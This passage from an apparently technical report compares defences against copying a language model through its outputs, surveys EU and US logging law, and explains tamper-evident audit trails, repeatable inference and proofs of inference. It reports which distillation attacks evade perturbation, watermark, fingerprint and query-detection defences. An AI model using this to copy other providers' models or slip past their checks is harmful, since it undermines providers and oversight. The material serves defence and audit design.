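| Mark answers so that a copy inherits a signal | Antidistillation fingerprinting, GINSEW, Radioactivity |
| Test whether a finished model is a copy | DuFFin |

The benchmark also covers six attacks. SeqKD, Model Leeching and QEDKS train the student directly on the teacher's answers, but differ in how they select questions or process answers. LoRD, SODA and GAD also use the student's own attempts. The main experiments allowed 1,000 queries. To compare attacks, the researchers copied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test defences, they copied Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct into Qwen2.5-7B and reported results for SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA.

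SODA, SeqKD and Model Leeching produced the most accurate students, averaging about 61% over six tests. GAD's students were the least accurate, at 55.8%. QEDKS students gave answers most like the teacher's but were less accurate than the top three, averaging 59.1%.

More queries did not reliably help the student models. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, the average for SeqKD stayed close to 60.7%, and the average for Model Leeching fell from 61.7% to 56.3%. The students were already capable and seem to have learned little from the extra answers. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to small copying efforts than to campaigns with millions of exchanges.

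#### Spoiling copies

How much a defence harmed the copy depended on the attack. The table shows the change in the student's average accuracy, in percentage points:

| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

These effects are far smaller than those originally claimed. One likely reason is that 80% of the questions in the shared pool were general requests from chatbot users, while the designers had tested their methods on reasoning problems. In some runs, there was also little copying to prevent. Even without a defence, the SeqKD student's answers resembled the teacher's about as much as unrelated text would. The results show that a large effect on mathematics problems may not carry over to a general assistant,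 but they don't refute the earlier experiments.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, reached a similar conclusion about simpler defences. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B and tried nine settings: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and removing the reasoning. He then tested the trained model on mathematics, programming and conversation.

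Only one of the 27 results showed substantial protection, when removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Removing it didn't harm programming, where the code itself shows how to solve the problem. In every other case, the student kept at least 93% of its usual score. Even when 30% of the training answers were deliberately wrong, its conversation score fell only from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, and its programming score rose slightly. A provider that used this defence would give its customers wrong answers at the same rate.

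Jiang used two models from the same family and a simple attacker, so the results may differ with other models or attackers. A more capable attacker should do at least as well.

#### Tracing copies

The signals that students inherited in the benchmark were often too weak to detect. The test for antidistillation fingerprinting found no signal in the SeqKD and SODA students and gave a p-value of about 0.88 for QEDKS. GINSEW separated marked from unmarked students most clearly under QEDKS, but its score moved in the wrong direction under SODA.

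Radioactivity, a form of green-list watermark, gave the most worrying results. These are its p-values, where a lower number is supposed to mean stronger evidence of the mark:

| Attack | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the test would have missed the marked SeqKD and SODA students and falsely detected a mark in two students that had not been trained on marked answers. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who reworded the marked answers before training. Rewording weakened the Radioactivity signal, which had not been statistically significant even without it, but also made the copies less faithful.

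DuFFin, the fingerprint test, did worse than chance at identifying copies. It measured how often each suspect model agreed with the original on 508 questions. The three copies scored 0.252, 0.254 and 0.467, while four models that were not copies scored between 0.278 and 0.705. The AUC was 0.167, so the test usually ranked a model that was not a copy above one that was. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same developer as the original, scored highest.

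#### Detecting queries

The three traffic detectors examined queries in batches of 50:

| Detector | SeqKD batches detected | QEDKS batches detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT easily detected QEDKS, which generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but almost completely missed SeqKD, which uses ordinary-looking questions. Two of the researchers behind the benchmark had helped design MMD, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. However, MMD's earlier success came with batches of 1,500 queries, which make small differences easier to see. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the researchers tested only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% rate reflects a single mistake.

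### What a match could prove

A reliable match would show that a suspect model's behaviour depends on the provider's secret key, most likely because someone trained the model on the provider's outputs. It would not show how much those outputs improved the model, who collected them, or whether the collector broke the terms of service. The model's developer might have found marked text on public web pages or bought it from one of the provider's customers.

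False claims of ownership can arise from a test whose assumptions don't hold. Such a test may give a tiny p-value, as probably happened with QEDKS. The two students that Radioactivity wrongly identified as marked were copies, so an accusation of copying would have been true, but the evidence for it would have been worthless. The same error could affect an innocent model. A similarity test may also flag a model as a copy because it shares a developer or similar training data with the original.

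A provider can also make a chance match look convincing by testing many keys and reporting only the best result. If it tried 1,000 keys, it might well find a p-value below 0.001 for an innocent model. The p-value is valid only if the provider chose the key before examining the suspect model. Adversaries could forge a match by training a model to reproduce another company's watermark.

If the bank wanted to use a watermark in a dispute, it should therefore deposit the key with an independent party before marking any answers. It should also run the same test on similar models that it knows were not copied from its own, and disclose how many models and keys it tried.

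### Specifying the attacker

The results for a single defence can differ so much because researchers make different assumptions about the attacker. Libon and colleagues propose stating these assumptions in three parts:

- The query budget is the total number of requests the attacker can send.
- The data budget is the number of different questions the attacker has available.
- The interface profile describes what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the response, and what comes back, such as text alone or text with log-probabilities.

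For the bank, the attacker might be a rival with 20,000 different questions about loans, enough accounts to send 200,000 requests, and access only to final answers. The two numbers need separate limits because requests cost money, while good questions take effort to collect. The framework does not count anything the attacker does on its own computers, since the provider can't control it.

The original test of antidistillation sampling assumed 5,231 questions, the same number of requests, and an interface that returned only text. When Libon and colleagues tested the defence against stronger attackers, its protection shrank considerably. They recommend basing budgets on a real attacker's resources, describing the interface the provider will use, and testing several kinds of attacker.

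Companies already use some output perturbation. Libon and colleagues cite the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The code showed that the service added invented tool definitions to its hidden instructions. They argue that a defence whose effectiveness is exaggerated can be worse than none, because the provider may stop looking for better protection.

### Customers flagged by mistake

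A provider can limit the harm to customers by altering answers only for suspicious accounts, as *Caliber* does. Wang and colleagues argue that the provider can then flag accounts more aggressively, because a customer flagged by mistake gets less accurate scores instead of losing access.

This argument is weak for a bank. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged about 1,000 honest requests a day. If the bank reduced accuracy on flagged requests to 80% of its usual level, honest customers would receive up to 200 extra wrong answers a day. If it accepted ten times as many false alarms to catch more copiers, the number of extra wrong answers could rise to 2,000 a day, twice the number of requests the copiers sent.

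Secretly lowering the quality of answers can also be worse for a customer than blocking her account. She will notice a block and can phone the bank, but if the assistant gives her the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, she may not find out until the deadline has passed.

The bank should therefore never alter fees, deadlines or other facts that customers act on. For a suspicious account, it could withhold log-probabilities, lower the request limit or ask for more proof of identity. It could also use shared seeds, which apply to every account and so don't require the bank to decide who is copying the model.

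## What the law requires providers and deployers to log

The broadest legal rules on audit trails are in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

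### The three logging articles

Article 12 concerns the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
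- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The law lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. This category excludes face checks that only confirm a customer's claimed identity. The log need not include inputs that produced no match, so it may not help an investigator find out why the system missed someone.

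Article 19 of the amended AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. This text comes from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act. Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

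Whoever controls a log therefore has to keep it. If a vendor hosts a bank's scoring system on its own servers, the vendor keeps the logs, but if the bank runs the software, the bank keeps them. The records may also be split, with the vendor holding the scores and the bank holding the loan officers' decisions, and none of the three articles requires anyone to combine them.

### What the articles leave open

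Apart from the biometric list, the Act doesn't name the events a system must record. A provider has to decide whether to log the full input, the output, the model version, the settings and the name of any employee who overruled the system. The logging articles also don't set a format or require the log to be tamper-evident.

Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events, but it does not expressly require the deployer to keep recording switched on. Other articles partly close this gap. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and the deployer must follow those instructions.

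Six months may also be too short. If the bank refused someone a loan in January and she complained in September, a log kept for the minimum period would be gone. She could argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a lending system should be longer, but the Act gives no figure. A provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator in the third year could perhaps learn how the system was supposed to work, but not what it did with her application.

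### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the duties were due to begin.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
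| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 stayed the same. The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

If the bank puts a scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only once the bank significantly changes its design. The exemption also extends to further copies of the system put into use after that date, as long as the design stays the same. A different system introduced after that date would have to comply from the start. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change, which matters for a bank that retrains every month. Systems intended for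 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The duties may also become narrower for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit particular AI Act requirements, including those of Articles 12 and 19. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements, including those of Article 19, into the machinery rules. Neither change affects credit scoring.

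The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance. Such an order could preserve logs that a company would otherwise delete after six months. The power would probably not apply to the bank's lending system, because national authorities generally supervise the systems that financial institutions provide.

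### The logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, could settle much of what Article 12 leaves open. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared way of structuring the records). It is designed for use alongside a risk management system.

National bodies finished voting on the draft on 11 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body (DIN), now gives the international standard a 2026 edition number, which suggests that its text is complete. The page lists the European version as a final draft.

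The European version matters more for the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, less than six months before the duties begin for credit scoring. That entry shows an earlier drafting stage than DIN's, so its publication date may also be outdated. The bank can already use the international text as a guide, but following it does not yet bring the legal presumption.

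### If the bank's model scores creditworthiness

Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. A system that does only one of these is still high-risk, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's summary, *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission published the guidelines in draft, as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act.

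The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons. The bank's scoring model could not qualify, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which includes automatically assessing someone's financial situation from personal data.

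Suppose the bank's loan model, though simple, meets the Act's definition of an AI system. It gave an applicant with four years at the bank and one missed payment a 73% chance of repaying. To reconstruct that decision, the bank would need the two inputs, the model version, the score, the cut-off for approval and the name of anyone who overruled the result. With the inputs and the right version, it could recalculate the score exactly. The Act doesn't list these fields, but they take up only a few lines per applicant, so the bank has little excuse for leaving any of them out.

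If the bank instead fine-tuned another company's language model to score applicants, it would also need information and technical access from that company to comply with the Act. The Act requires a written agreement between them covering both. The agreement should require the company to give each model version a permanent identifier and notify the bank of any change, since otherwise the bank's logs might not show which model produced a score.

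Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep AI logs as part of their financial-services documentation, and following those rules also satisfies the Act's duty to monitor the system. The bank can therefore add the scoring logs to an existing archive. It should keep them at least as long as the loan file, because a score is hard to defend without its log.

### If the model only drafts replies

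ADVANT Nctm reports that the guidelines exclude systems used only for customer service from the credit-scoring category. An assistant that only answers questions or drafts replies would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, so none of the three logging articles would apply. The customer who was told in March that she was too late to dispute her card payment could not rely on the AI Act to make the bank keep a log of the exchange.

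The bank would still have to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that this duty applied from August despite the delay to the high-risk rules. The duty probably wouldn't apply if the assistant only wrote drafts for an employee to check and send, since the customer would then be dealing with the employee.

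An assistant can also become high-risk without the bank intending it. If a customer asks whether she would qualify for a £10,000 loan, the assistant might look up her account and reply that her missed payments make approval unlikely. That looks like assessing her creditworthiness, whatever the bank calls the product. The bank should either block such answers or treat the system as high-risk.

### Health and financial records in the United States

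Two older American regimes impose more specific duties. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. Like Article 12, the rule lets the organisation choose which events to record, but it expressly requires someone to review the logs. The US health department proposed more detailed security requirements in January 2025, so a hospital should check whether a final version has replaced these provisions.

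Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records that securities brokers and dealers must keep, including business communications, and sets how long they must keep each type. Under amendments adopted in 2022, a firm that stores these records electronically can either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion that allows the original to be recreated.

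Under Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, lenders must generally keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision.

| Rule | What the organisation keeps | Minimum period | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging articles | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Six months | Not specified |
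| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems with health information | Six years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs | No specific method for logs |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Listed business records | Three or six years for most | Unalterable storage or a full trail of changes |
| Regulation B | Credit applications and the information used | 25 months for consumer credit | Not specified |

These rules do not replace an AI audit trail. If a broker's AI assistant sends a client a message about an investment, the firm probably has to keep it for three years, just as if an employee had written it. But the message alone would not show which model wrote it, what hidden instructions the model followed or what account data it received. An AI log can record these details, which can help explain why the assistant wrote what it did.

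### Incident reports and outside audits

Recent state laws on the largest AI developers can be mistaken for logging requirements. An event log continuously records events, including ordinary requests, and usually stays inside the organisation. An incident report goes to an authority after something has gone seriously wrong. In an outside audit, an independent party periodically checks whether a company has followed its own rules or the law.

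California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

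SB 53 imposes no general duty to log individual requests, and it defines critical incidents narrowly. Wrong advice about a card payment would not qualify. A rival copying a model through its interface would not qualify either, because the category for stolen weights requires a resulting death or injury. All three laws almost certainly do not apply to the bank anyway, because it only fine-tuned a model that another company had trained.

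Logs still matter to the companies these laws cover. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident will struggle to establish what happened if its systems kept no record, and an auditor without logs has to rely heavily on what the company's staff say. The EU requires deployers both to keep logs and, when they identify a serious incident, to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

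### How specific the duties should be

Critics of the EU rules can point out that a bank might record very little and still claim to comply. One bank could log only the time and score of each application, while another could also log the inputs, the model version and the loan officer's decision. Both could argue that their logs support monitoring, but only the second could show a rejected applicant what had happened. The European Union acknowledged that late standards and guidance had increased the burden on companies, and that both were needed to reduce the risk of countries applying the rules differently.

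Leaving the details to standards also gives the bodies that write them a lot of influence. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, calls on the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A rejected applicant has a strong interest in what the logging standard contains, but is unlikely to know that anyone is drafting it.

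The argument for flexibility is that Article 12 has to cover loan models, language models and medical scanners, which all need different records. A few numbers are enough to reproduce a decision by the bank's loan model. Reproducing a language model's answer requires the whole prompt and the settings, and even then the answer may differ. A fixed list would also become outdated. One written in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would probably have left out reasoning traces and the instructions an AI agent sends to other software. A rule requiring everyone to log everything would create large stores of sensitive data, which can conflict with data-protection law.

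These are good reasons not to impose one list on every system, but they don't justify having no list for credit scoring. Lawmakers wrote one for remote biometric identification, and credit scoring is also a narrow use with serious consequences for individuals. A short minimum list covering the inputs, model version, score, cut-off and human reviewer would cost banks little, and they could still choose their own software. The retention period could last as long as an applicant can challenge the decision, which would suit lending better than a six-month minimum shared with every other high-risk system.

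## How a tamper-evident audit trail is built

The law mostly lets an organisation decide what its audit trail contains. The bank can start from the questions an investigator might ask about a disputed answer, and record whatever would settle them. It then has to show that nobody, including its own staff, has changed the records since.

### One log entry

Suppose the customer who complained in June had asked on 12 March whether she could still dispute a card payment from 1 December. The bank's entry for the exchange might look like this:

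| Field | Value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 18,204,771 | Is a neighbouring entry missing? |
| Time | 12 March, 09:14:07 UTC | Which rules applied when she asked? |
| Caller | Customer 40711, through the app | Who asked? |
| Model version | Assistant 14, with the hash of its weight file | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Prompt-template version | 31 | Which standing instructions did the model receive? |
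| Input | Her question, or its hash | What exactly did she ask? |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 5512 | How did the software pick the tokens? |
| Retrieved documents | Card-dispute rules, version 6 | Which rules did the model see? |
| Tool calls | Payment lookup, which returned "1 December" | What did the system look up or change? |
| Output | "You are too late to dispute this payment", or its hash | What did she read? |
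| Human override | None | Did an employee change or approve the answer? |

The entry shows that the mistake occurred because the search software retrieved an old version of the rules. Version 6 gave customers 90 days to dispute a payment, and she asked after 101. Version 7, which the bank had introduced on 1 March, gave them 120 days, so she could have disputed the payment until 31 March. Without a record of the version, an investigator might have blamed the model, although it correctly applied the rule it received.

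Version numbers help only if the bank also keeps the old models, templates and documents. It should log changes to the system as well as requests. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype whose entries carry identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an auditor can list, for example, every approval to put a model into service.

The bank can store the question and answer in the log, or keep them in a separate database and log only their hashes, which work like fingerprints. The second option lets the bank erase the text later without breaking the log. But a hash can only confirm a text that someone still has, so the bank can't use it to recover an answer the database has lost.

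### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the input gives a very different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

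In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the formula as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype mentioned above uses the word "GENESIS" instead. With invented four-character hashes, a chain of three entries looks like this:

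| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks about a blocked card | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | The assistant answers "you are too late" | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | A customer asks about an overdraft | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose an employee changes the answer in entry 2 to "you have until 31 March". A checking program recalculates the entry's hash, gets e05a instead of b940, and reports a mismatch. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e05a, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still contains b940. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash from 2fd8 to 91c7, so any entry after it no longer matches either. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later hash, but the last one will differ from any copy that someone outside the bank has kept.

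The software must always write the same entry in the same way, because a different field order would produce a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, therefore converts each entry to a standard format before hashing it. Its checking program also distinguishes between gaps in the sequence numbers, broken links and altered entries, so an investigator knows where to look.

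### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To prove that the customer's exchange is in a log of one million entries, the bank would have to supply a hash for every later entry, an average of 500,000 hashes, or 16 MB. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, reduces the proof to 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same structure for its public logs of website certificates, the files that vouch for a website's identity. The rules below come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. For a log of four entries, the software calculates:

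| Hash | Calculated from |
|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | Entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| h12 | h1 and h2 |
| h34 | h3 and h4 |
| Root | h12 and h34 |

Before hashing, the software adds one prefix to entries and a different one to pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The root hash depends on every entry in the log.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the customer's exchange, entry 2, the bank supplies only h1 and h34. Her lawyer hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34 to get a root. If it matches the root the bank has already signed, the entry was in the log when the bank signed it. The lawyer doesn't need to see anyone else's messages.

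Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For one million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. After a year, with 365 million entries, the proof would need at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains the earlier version unchanged. Suppose an auditor kept the root of the four-entry log, and the log has since grown to seven entries. The bank supplies one hash, h567, which covers the three new entries. The auditor combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the bank had changed entry 2 in the meantime, it could not find a value of h567 that made the result match the new root. Proofs for other log sizes need a few more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

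In Crosby and Wallach's design, a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. Their 2009 prototype processed 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, far more than the bank's average of 12 requests a second.

They also showed how to prove that a list of search results is complete. The bank could flag every entry in which an employee overrode the model, and the software would then flag each pair of hashes that contained a flagged entry. A regulator who asked for all the overrides could see that the branches missing from the results contained no flags. This wouldn't reveal an override that the system failed to flag when it happened.

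### Why the log needs an outside witness

These hashes don't stop the bank from rewriting its own log. The bank holds all the entries and the signing key, so it could change one answer, recalculate everything after it and produce a log that passes every internal check. Someone outside the bank therefore needs to hold an earlier root.

The bank's software can regularly sign a checkpoint that contains the log's name, its number of entries and its root, and send it to a witness, an independent organisation. The witness then does the following:

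1. It obtains a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted to the new one.
2. It checks the proof and refuses to sign if the proof fails.
3. It adds its own signature, called a cosignature, and stores the new checkpoint.

The witness needs very little storage because it can discard the older checkpoint. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added three witnesses to a small public service that looks up encryption keys, which delayed each update by less than a second. A much larger example is the Go programming language's checksum database, which records the hashes of published software packages. According to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), independent parties check the database continuously, so users don't have to trust its operator.

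#### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the customer and the other to the regulator. Each log would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues warn that this "split view" evades the checks built into Certificate Transparency. Witnesses can prevent it if people accept only checkpoints with enough cosignatures. If two of three witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers share at least one member, and an honest witness would not sign both versions.

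The bank should use only witnesses that it doesn't control. In Valsorda's example, the organisation that operates the key service also operates one of its three witnesses. That witness could sign both versions of the log. If the other two each saw and signed a different version, both versions would have two cosignatures.

Cloud services raise a similar problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the integrity checks in AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging cloud activity, depend on Amazon being trustworthy. This may be acceptable in a dispute between the bank and a customer, but not in one between the bank and Amazon.

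#### Keeping the entries private

The bank can't publish its customers' questions, but witnesses don't need to see them. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes a private log that sends out only checkpoints. These reveal how many entries the log has and how often the bank signs a checkpoint, but not what the entries contain.

The operator has to announce a maximum interval between checkpoints so that a missing one is noticeable. Entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint have no outside protection. If the bank sent a checkpoint every minute, about 700 entries would normally lack this protection, and an employee would have about a minute to change one without leaving evidence. With one checkpoint a day, up to a million entries would lack it.

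The witness must also compare each checkpoint with the last one it accepted. A service that only adds a timestamp can prove that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, but it would sign two conflicting histories without detecting the conflict.

### Missing and false entries

A witnessed log protects the integrity of what the bank recorded, but it can't show that the bank recorded everything or that the records were true to begin with.

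| Problem | Would a witnessed log reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes or deletes an entry after a checkpoint | Yes | – |
| The system never records a request | No | A receipt held by the customer, or a separate count of requests |
| The bank keeps a second log | No | Receipts for entries missing from the log it presents |
| The system records the wrong model version | No | Replay, hardware attestation or a proof of inference |
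| The system correctly records a wrong answer | No | The bank's rules and account records |

Mih is blunt about the limits, noting that a perfectly witnessed log of false records is still a set of false records.

Certificate Transparency suggests a way to detect missing entries. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, that is evidence of a fault. Similarly, the bank's app could save a receipt with each answer, signed by the bank and containing hashes of the question and the answer. If the exchange were later missing from the log, the customer would have signed evidence that it took place.

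Receipts don't help if the bank fails to issue them. Certificate Transparency aims to solve this by having browsers eventually reject certificates that are not in a log. The app could likewise refuse to show an answer without a receipt, but the bank also writes the app, so an outsider would have to check that it does this. A simpler precaution is to count requests at a separate point in the network and compare the total with the log every day.

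### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator could try to test the log by running the customer's question through the old model again, but the answer may differ even with the same prompt, settings and random seed. This can happen even at temperature 0, where the software always chooses the most likely token instead of picking one at random. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two fours to get 8, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

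Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its additions. The number of other customers online can therefore change an answer, even though the model never mixes their questions. The paper reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different responses with standard software, but only one after the laboratory made the calculations independent of batch size.

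A tiny difference in one token's score can change the rest of a response. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token in first place and changed everything after it. When they varied only the other requests in a batch, the responses to the same request matched in just 52.59% of comparisons.

#### The cost of repeatable answers

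The standard solution is to fix the order of additions in every calculation, whatever the batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that this reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for a more optimised version in the serving software SGLang.

CoRun has less overhead because it keeps the faster calculations and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in fixed-size batches, filling any empty places with dummy data. This produced 15 to 324% more tokens per second than the standard solution. But it wastes computation when few customers are online, so it suits a busy server better than the bank's assistant at night.

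*LLM-42* (2026) generates a response quickly, checks it with a repeatable calculation and redoes any part that differs. This saves the most work when only a few requests need repeatable answers. The bank doesn't know in March which answers customers will dispute in June, so it would need to make nearly all of them repeatable.

BlockLock gives each request a fixed position and width within a batch of fixed size. It added only 0.5 to 0.8% to the response time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Qi and colleagues timed fixed groups of requests rather than a live queue, so the bank should test BlockLock on its own traffic before relying on that figure.

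These methods guarantee the same answer only on the same hardware and software. To replay a March answer in June, the bank would need to have kept the March system or be able to rebuild it. A matching replay would then be good evidence that the entry was correct, provided the investigator could be sure the bank had supplied the right weights.

### Proving which model ran

Hardware attestation can provide that assurance without a replay. A processor with a protected area hashes the software and model it loads, and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The bank can store this signed statement with the log entry. Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that anyone relying on attestation has to trust the hardware. The evidence therefore also depends on the maker's signing keys and the chip's physical security.

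A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The bank first publishes a hash that commits it to a particular set of weights. It can then prove that those weights produced the recorded answer from the recorded input, and the person checking the proof doesn't need the weights.

These proofs used to be hopelessly slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. Sable takes about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion, although the two systems ran on different hardware. Its costs for a text of 4,096 tokens are:

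| Measure | Sable |
|---|---|
| Time to create the proof, on one graphics processor | 92.5 seconds |
| Computing time, compared with producing the answer | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Price | 6.4 cents |
| Size of the proof | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check it, on one processor core | 19 seconds |

If all of the bank's million daily requests were this long, proving every answer would cost $64,000 a day and keep about 1,070 graphics processors busy. But the calculation can be repeated exactly, so the bank could create a proof only when a customer complained. Proofs for a hundred complaints a day would take less than three hours on one processor and cost $6.40.

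To do this, the bank would have to use Sable's special version of the model for every customer, because a proof about that version doesn't verify an answer from the ordinary one. The special version replaces approximate decimals with whole numbers, and its most likely token matched the original model's in 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the special versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. Sable also doesn't hide the weights completely, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

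Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 MB. But by default each proof checks a single token, so it wouldn't establish that the model wrote the customer's whole answer. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

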